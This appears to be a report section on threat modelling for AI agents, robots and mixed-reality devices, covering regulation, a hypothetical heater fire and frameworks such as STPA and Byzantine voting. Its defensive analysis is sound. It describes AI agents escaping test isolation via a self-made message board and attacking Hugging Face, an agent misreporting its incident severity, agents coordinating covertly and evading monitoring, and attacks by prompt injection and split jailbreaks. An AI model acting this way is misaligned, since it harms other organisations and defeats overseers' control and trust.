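In the United States, much of the work on agent security comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance is voluntary for companies. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked how organisations might identify agents and which existing standards would need to change. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and in October NIST published ten principles based partly on them.

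NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from its principal's, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. An agent should not decide its own permissions or be able to alter the record of its actions. These principles would make it easier to trace an action to one agent, though they wouldn't stop an agent from accepting a false message as true. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

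NIST plans more detailed guidance in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, with separate sets of security controls for single agents and multi-agent systems. (US federal agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order.) By early December 2026, NIST had listed an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents.

The October incident practices leave another gap. By the Mitiga executive's reading, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so it falls outside the practices' definition of an incident. The practices are also written mainly for the organisations that train and test agents, rather than for victims such as Hugging Face.

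### Mixed reality

Mixed reality has no comparable rules of its own. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act covers flaws in a headset's software, data protection law covers what its cameras record about people, and the General Product Safety Regulation covers physical dangers to consumers. The AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and this ban might cover the worst dark patterns.

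These laws leave the design of the display mostly to its maker. They don't specify how much of the wearer's view an app may cover, how a closed headset should fail safely, or who may attach a virtual object to somebody else's building. A regulator could object to a dangerous headset under the general safety rules, but the maker has fewer specific requirements to meet than a carmaker does.

### A false message, a pair of glasses and a robot

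Suppose Maya wears glasses running an assistant that can read her messages and command her home robot. The glasses, assistant and robot each come from a different company. A message that appears to be from her landlord says an electrician has repaired the heater in the spare room and asks her to test it. The assistant places a green "repaired" label over the heater and asks whether the robot should switch it on. Maya agrees, but the heater is still faulty and starts a fire.

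Asking the user for confirmation is a standard remedy for software agents, but it fails here because the question and the label both rely on the same false message, so Maya's approval adds no independent evidence. The assistant could have shown her the message with its sender's address, or suggested that she call the landlord on a number she already had.

The duties depend on how the message caused the harm. If the message contained a hidden instruction that made the assistant vouch for the repair, an attacker has probably exploited a vulnerability in the assistant. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the assistant's developer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain of this, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The developer must also inform affected users.

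If the message was merely false, it is much less clear that the assistant had a vulnerability, since it accurately reported what the message said. If the landlord meant to write to the tenant upstairs, the same fire happened without an attacker.

| Company | Duties that apply in the EU | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses maker | Report exploited flaws in the glasses, and meet the Cyber Resilience Act's other requirements from December 2027 | Whether a correctly displayed label is true |
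| Assistant's developer | The same for the assistant's app, and tell users that it is an AI system | Whether an ordinary message justifies a physical action |
| Robot maker | The same for the robot, and meet the safety law for its type of product | Whether a valid command is sensible |

Some laws do cover connections between products. The General Product Safety Regulation requires makers to consider which other products people can be expected to use with theirs. If the robot counts as machinery, the new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, also requires that connecting another device to it does not create a hazard. A regulator could argue that the robot maker should have foreseen the danger of letting an assistant switch on heaters. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require products to limit how much they disrupt the availability of services provided by other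 devices, but neither the robot nor the heater became unavailable in this case.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help Maya recover her losses if the products went on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows several companies to be liable for the same damage. But she would still generally have to show that at least one of the products was defective, and the evidence would be spread across three companies' records.

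None of these laws clearly makes one company responsible for testing the glasses, the assistant and the robot together, keeping a joint record of their actions, or stopping all three when something goes wrong. For a car, that responsibility would fall mainly on the manufacturer, which chooses the parts and applies for approval, but Maya combined these products herself.

The company that offers that button could reasonably take on the missing duties. If the assistant's developer advertises that its product works with the robot, it could test the combination and agree with the robot maker on which actions need independent confirmation. The robot maker could block remote commands to operate heaters unless someone had inspected them. This would inconvenience a user who wanted to come home to a warm room, but the robot could still switch on a heater that its owner had already approved.

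## Threat models that could cover all three settings

A company that wanted to test Maya's glasses, assistant and robot together would need a threat model that covers all three. Researchers usually assume a dishonest sender when they study cars, a malicious text when they study assistants, and a malicious app when they study headsets. None of these models fully covers an attack that starts as a text and ends by moving a robot's arm. Four existing approaches might: an attacker model written for multi-agent systems, the theory of how groups withstand lying members, security organisations' catalogues of threats, and a method from safety engineering that doesn't assume an attacker.

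### Describing the attacker

Security engineers usually describe attackers by identity, intent, motivation, capability and opportunity. Schroeder de Witt adds several axes for attackers who work through agents: the source of intent, how much the agents do without further human direction (delegated autonomy), which agents the attacker can reach from their position in the network, access to shared state such as a common memory, and how far the effects spread (the radius of influence).

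| Axis | False detections between cars | Self-replicating prompts | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of intent | A person | A person | Habits the agents had learned, and a goal from OpenAI |
| Delegated autonomy | Low: software carries out a fixed plan | Medium: assistants pass the prompt on unaided | High: agents chose the target and the means |
| Position | One car near the victim | Outside at first, then every infected assistant | Inside a test, linked by a message board |
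| Radius of influence | Cars in radio range | Contacts of contacts | Several organisations |
| Access to shared state | The current round of scans | Mailboxes and memory files | The message board and stored keys |

The attacker on the road controls one car throughout the attack, whereas an attacker using a self-replicating prompt gains assistants as it spreads. Schroeder de Witt calls this second kind of attacker an expanding coalition. A defence that can withstand two compromised agents may therefore work at first but fail once the prompt compromises a third.

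Schroeder de Witt also lists eight dimensions along which attacks vary:

- whether anyone can detect the attack
- whether it sits in one agent or is spread over many
- whether it reaches agents that never dealt with the attacker
- whether it combines steps that each look harmless
- how long it takes
- whether investigators can trace it
- whether anybody intended it
- whether anyone can undo the harm

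He argues that difficulties on several dimensions compound. The dimensions also help in choosing a defence. The Waymo stoppage was obvious within hours, so better detection of stopped cars would not have helped much. A malicious line in an agent's memory file might go unnoticed for weeks, so the agent's owner needs limits that work without detection. Agents may also coordinate secretly through messages that look harmless, which is another reason to limit their permissions and resources in advance.

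This model describes the self-replicating prompts, the Unitree worm and the attack on Hugging Face well, because in all three the important question is how far the effects can spread. It is less useful for a printed sign that misleads one robot or a fake home screen that deceives one wearer, because it relies on a definition of multi-agent systems that requires at least two AI agents. The model provides a good list of questions but no procedure for answering them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) tries to make the radius of influence measurable by graphing which agents can influence which others, but an analyst still has to choose how much influence counts as a link.

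### Secure parts and an insecure whole

Schroeder de Witt's central claim is that security is non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. If so, checking each agent separately is not enough to show that the whole system is safe.

In one of his examples, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried to get language models to write vulnerable code. Claude 3 Opus was capable but usually refused harmful requests, while a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards broken complied but was less capable. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave Claude the difficult parts that looked innocent and Llama the openly harmful ones, the two models together succeeded 43% of the time. Both models are now old, but a better refusal policy would not necessarily prevent this, because the requests Claude received looked harmless.

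The same thing can happen without an attacker. In another experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions from the rewritten text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A loss of about 6% per rewrite would produce this fall, and someone who tested only one rewrite might consider that acceptable.

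These examples show that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but some security properties do carry over from the parts to the whole. If ten agents can each spend at most €100 and none can raise its limit or create more agents, together they can't spend more than €1,000, whatever they say to each other. *Bounded Agents* (2026) offers guarantees of this kind for agents that delegate tasks. The guarantees hold only within a single session, so an attacker could still spread the steps of an attack over several sessions, and the paper's tests used only synthetic tasks.

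Agents can also do harm without exceeding their permissions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studied pairs of agents that competed for a shared resource. One agent could harm the other by misreporting its own state, for example by exaggerating the severity of its incident to get ahead in the queue. The agent had permission to report incidents, so checking permissions alone would not stop it. The experiments did not test larger groups, in which agents could also form coalitions.

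### Outvoting a liar

Cryptographers and engineers have studied dishonest members of a group for more than forty years. They call an agent Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different members different things. A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if its honest members can still agree.

Suppose cars A, B and C must all make the same decision, and one of them may be lying. A tells B to brake, but C says that A told it to drive on. Either A sent two different messages or C is misreporting A's message, and B can't tell which. If a fourth car, D, joins them, B can compare A's message with the reports from C and D and follow the majority. If C is lying, A's message and D's report are still correct. If A is lying, B, C and D all compare the same three messages and reach the same decision.

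In general, n members can agree without signatures despite f liars only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) attributes this bound to 1982 work by Lamport and colleagues. One explanation is that up to f members may never answer, so a member has to decide after hearing from n − f. Up to f of those answers may be false, leaving as few as n − 2f true ones. The true answers are sure to outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f. Ten cars can therefore tolerate three faulty cars among them, but nine can tolerate only two.

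Signatures relax the bound, because C could show B the message that A signed. Connected cars do sign their messages, but Byzantine agreement only ensures that the honest cars reach the same decision, which could be to brake for a pedestrian who doesn't exist.

For measurements, robust averaging limits how far a false report can move the result. Suppose four cars report that a stopped lorry is 19, 20, 20 and 21 metres away, and a fifth falsely reports 80. The mean is 32 metres. If the software drops the highest and lowest reports, the mean of the remaining three is 20.3 metres. Whatever distance the fifth car reports, this trimmed mean stays between 19.7 and 20.3 metres.

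If at most f of at least 2f + 1 cars send false reports, dropping the f highest and f lowest reports always keeps the remaining reports within the range of the honest ones. Any false report above all the honest ones must be among the f highest, and any below them all must be among the f lowest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies a version of this method to language-model agents that each receive messages only from their neighbours. Its guarantees depend on how well the network is connected, because an agent can't remove the effect of false reports by averaging if most of its neighbours send them.

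Now suppose the lorry is really 80 metres away. Four of the cars run the same detection model, which misjudges the distance to this unusual trailer, and the fifth runs a different one. The reports are again 19, 20, 20, 21 and 80, and the result is still 20.3 metres, but the software has now discarded the only correct report.

The theorem still holds, because it promised nothing if four of five members were wrong. The mistake is to assume that members fail separately. If each of five cars is wrong 5% of the time, independently, three or more are wrong together in about 0.12% of cases. If all five run the same model and always fail together, a majority is wrong in 5% of cases, so voting adds nothing. Similarly, if every pair of cars has errors with correlation ρ, averaging n reports is only as good as averaging

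n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five cars are worth 1.7 independent cars, and even a thousand are worth less than two.

Agents that vote on a decision can make the same mistake even if they run different software. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that even independently developed versions of a program can have correlated failures. It warns that language models with different prompts or roles may still share the weaknesses of their model family, and proposes choosing voters by how often they have been wrong together. Voters can also make the same mistake because they share data. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could poison a database that every agent searches, so that all the agents retrieve the same corrupted material and their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

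Agents that run on language models may also fail to agree when none of them is lying. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number that one of them had proposed, with no reason to prefer any particular number. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds. The larger of two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs, but in only 59.1% when its instructions said there might be malicious agents. When the researchers added actual malicious agents, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number.

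Both models were small, so newer ones may well do better. But ordinary software could solve the version without dishonest agents in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. A developer who needs agents to agree should therefore use ordinary software for the counting and use the models only to generate opinions.

Of the cases, Byzantine fault tolerance best fits false detections shared between cars, provided that several honest cars can see the same spot. It also needs a limit on the number of malicious members, and *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, notes that their share can change while an open system is running. A self-replicating prompt is designed to increase that share. The approach offers almost no protection against a printed sign, a calendar invitation or a deceptive headset, because there is no group to outvote the attacker. Averaging also works better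 for distances than for choices, because a choice between valve A and valve B has no useful midpoint.

Where it does apply, it gives a precise guarantee of how many lying agents the system can withstand, which none of the other approaches offers.

### Catalogues of threats

Most companies will start from a published catalogue. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, maintains a list of threats to AI agents. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies that list to systems of several agents. OWASP's page showed no newer version in November 2026.

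The guide is often used alongside MAESTRO, a framework that Huang (2025) introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Huang argues that older methods such as Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types, don't explicitly consider how several AI agents interact. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: the models, the data, the frameworks for building agents, the infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of users and other agents. An analyst examines the threats to each layer, then looks for attacks that cross between layers.

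For example, the calendar invitation to Gemini entered through the data layer, misled the orchestrator in the framework layer and opened a window in the user's home. The framework was published 17 months before the attack on Hugging Face but fits it surprisingly well. Huang's threats to evaluation include manipulated test results and agents that evade monitoring, and his threats to infrastructure include moving from one compromised part of a system to others. An analyst who considered those threats might have asked whether agents under test could reach the scorer.

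OWASP (2025) also published a shorter *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Its entries include poisoned memory, spoofed messages between agents, cascading failures, and confident explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. The last is close to what happened when Maya agreed to switch on the heater, although her assistant may also have treated the message as true.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and includes countermeasures and case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, from September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, which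 was out by November 2025, and says version 5.4.0 added more techniques involving agents in February 2026. The training organisation EC-Council gives an undated count of 170 techniques and 57 case studies, though the techniques figure may include sub-techniques.

ATLAS now grades the evidence for each technique, starting with "feasible" for those that have worked only in research. This helps a company avoid spending its whole budget on attacks that nobody has tried outside a laboratory. ATLAS can also show where to concentrate defences. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop several attacks.

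Both catalogues are most detailed about software. ATLAS includes some physical methods, such as printed patterns and laser pointers, according to a copy of its entries kept by MISP, a threat-sharing project. Huang also mentions stickers on stop signs, but no MAESTRO layer is devoted to a robot's body or a wearer's perception. For ordinary flaws such as the Bluetooth error in Unitree's robots, an analyst also needs ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques against company networks alone in the October 2026 version.

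A catalogue lists named attacks, with examples and countermeasures that others have tried. It can't show that a system is safe, because the next attack may not be in it. ATLAS gained 18 techniques in about two months of 2025, so an assessment based on it soon needs repeating. The robotaxi stoppages are hard to place in any of these catalogues because nobody used an attack technique.

### Starting from the dangerous action

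System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method developed at MIT, starts by identifying the outcomes that must be prevented. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains its premise, drawn from Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, that most accidents in complex systems that depend on software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken part.

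The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes each controller as sending control actions to a process and receiving feedback from it. The analysts consider how each control action could be unsafe, then look for scenarios that would cause these unsafe actions.

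*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can go wrong. The table applies this checklist to a remote worker's confirmation that a robotaxi may cross a junction whose traffic lights are out.

| Problem | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Absent | No answer arrives, and the car blocks the junction |
| Incorrect | The worker sends the car into the path of a fire engine |
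| Mistimed | The answer arrives after the traffic has changed |
| Out of order | The worker frees the second car in a line before the first |
| Prolonged | The car relies on the same answer at the next junction |
| Stopped early | The worker withdraws the answer when the car is halfway across |

A car might get no answer because a fire has cut the power and hundreds of cars are sending requests at once, because the mobile network has failed, or because a saboteur has switched off the traffic lights. Before it knows which of these will happen, the company can decide that a car must be able to clear a junction without an answer. STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, follows the same steps but adds deliberate causes to the scenarios.

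This makes STPA the best fit for the robotaxi stoppages. It also works for a car that brakes for a nonexistent pedestrian, a drone that lands on a crowded roof and a technician who closes the wrong valve, since each involves a clear action that is dangerous in some circumstances. STPA produces safety requirements, each traceable to a loss it should prevent.

STPA is weaker when the dangerous connection isn't in the diagram. OpenAI's engineers would probably have drawn each agent in the hacking test as isolated, because that was the design, and so missed the message board that the agents made themselves. Worms and self-replicating prompts are also awkward to analyse this way, since a diagram of one robot or assistant doesn't show how many others it will infect.

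The method also takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Language models can go through the checklist with less effort, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at it. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool and found that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. A company that uses a model to look for prompt injection risks therefore has to protect that model from prompt injection too.

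### One shared model or several connected ones

The table gives a judgement of whether each approach would have led an analyst to the main cause of each case. Other analysts might disagree with some entries marked "partly".

| Case | Schroeder de Witt's attacker model | Byzantine fault tolerance | OWASP, MAESTRO and ATLAS | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections between cars | Yes | If several honest cars see the spot | Partly | Yes |
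| Printed signs | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unitree robots | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Robotaxi stoppages | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Calendar invitations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-replicating prompts | Yes | Only while few agents are infected | Yes | Partly |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly |
| False objects in shared augmented reality | Yes | If there are several independent maps | Partly | Yes |
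| Deceptive headsets | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

STPA is strong on dangerous actions and Schroeder de Witt's attacker model is strong on how effects spread, so the two could be combined into a single model for all three settings. Attacks can spread from a headset to a robot, and three teams with separate models may each assume that another team has checked a message. A shared model is probably worth the effort if one company runs everything, as in a warehouse with its own robots, headsets and assistants, because the company can see every connection and change any part.

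The main argument against a shared model is its size. If three products each have 20 control actions, they would have about 960 loss scenarios in total, based on the estimate for a small system. An attack could combine two of these scenarios in about 460,000 ways. Most would be irrelevant, but somebody would have to work out which. The experts also need different details, since a forged scan matters for a fraction of a second and a forged map entry can last for years. They may learn little from a model general enough to cover both, beyond the fact that someone could send false information.

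A shared threat model also needs an owner, because none of Maya's three suppliers can inspect the others' software or would want to wait for the others before releasing an update.

The alternative is for each company to keep its own threat model and state what it assumes about the others. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. A component promises a guarantee G as long as an assumption A about its inputs is true. If the first component's guarantee is enough to satisfy the second one's assumption, then

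A₁ ⇒ G₁ ⇒ A₂ ⇒ G₂,

and the second component's guarantee depends only on the first one's assumption. Nobody has to analyse both components in full detail. Many of the failures in the cases are broken links in such a chain. Google's orchestrator assumed that the calendar agent's output was safe to read, but the calendar agent had never guaranteed that, because its output included titles written by strangers.

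If two assistants each accept a claim because the other has confirmed it, both of their assumptions are satisfied even though neither assistant has any evidence. At least one of them needs an outside source of evidence, such as a sensor or a telephone call.

This approach would not have prevented the experiment in which Jones and colleagues combined two language models. The attacker carried the text from one model to the other, so there was no connection between the models for their makers to describe. Schroeder de Witt's view of the whole system is still necessary for such cases.

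### An interface record for a virtual arrow

Companies that connect their products need to write these assumptions down, and a diagram of which agents communicate isn't enough. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) notes that two systems with similar connections can differ greatly in security, depending on how they manage identity, authority, shared state and group decisions. *SoK* similarly distinguishes between information, state, decisions, authority and security controls crossing a boundary. These two papers suggest most of what a minimum record should include, and the cases suggest the rest.

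The table shows such a record for the arrow at valve A, assuming a maintenance robot now does the technician's job. The supervisor places the arrow with a headset, a server stores it in a shared map, and the robot reads it from there.

| Entry | The arrow at valve A |
|---|---|
| What crosses the boundary | A position in the shared map and an instruction to close the valve |
| What the sender's identity proves | That someone used the supervisor's account |
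| Evidence for the content | The position of the supervisor's headset when placing the arrow |
| Condition of the sender | No current security warning about the headset or the account |
| Valid until | The end of the shift, or the next change to the map |
| What both sides depend on | The map server, which locates both the headset and the robot |
| What the robot may do on this alone | Go to the valve and read its number |
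| What needs other evidence | Turning the valve, which requires a matching number in the work order |
| If a check fails | Leave the valve alone and call the control room |
| How to withdraw it | The operator deletes the arrow, and the robot checks for it again before turning the valve |

The entry on shared dependencies guards against the mistake in the five-car example. The robot's position comes from the same server as the arrow, so it is not evidence that the robot is at the right valve, whereas the work order is evidence if it comes from a different system.

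The entry on the sender's condition follows a proposal in *Agent-ZTA* (2026). If an agent's security deteriorates, for example because its device shows signs of compromise, the agents it delegates work to should lose some authority too. A robot that received an arrow from a suspect headset might then only be allowed to report the valve's number. This would stop some attacks that nobody has fully identified, but a false warning about the supervisor's headset could also stop the robot from closing a valve in an emergency.

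The two companies should agree on most of the record when they connect their products, so that each message supplies only entries such as the time and the sender's condition. Otherwise an attacker with the supervisor's account could send an arrow and claim that no further evidence was needed. The robot's maker also has to build the checks into the robot, because a record that exists only in a contract won't stop the robot from turning a valve.

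Keeping such records takes work. Ten products that all connect to each other have 45 connections, and an update to one product may change nine of them. Standard records for common types of connection, such as an assistant that sends commands to a home robot, would reduce this work.

A record also covers only the connections that somebody knows about. An operator can stop some of the others by blocking any connection that has no record. This is feasible for agents in a test if the isolation works, but OpenAI's isolation did not work. It is much harder in a plant, where a robot can read any sign on the wall and any passer-by can put one up.
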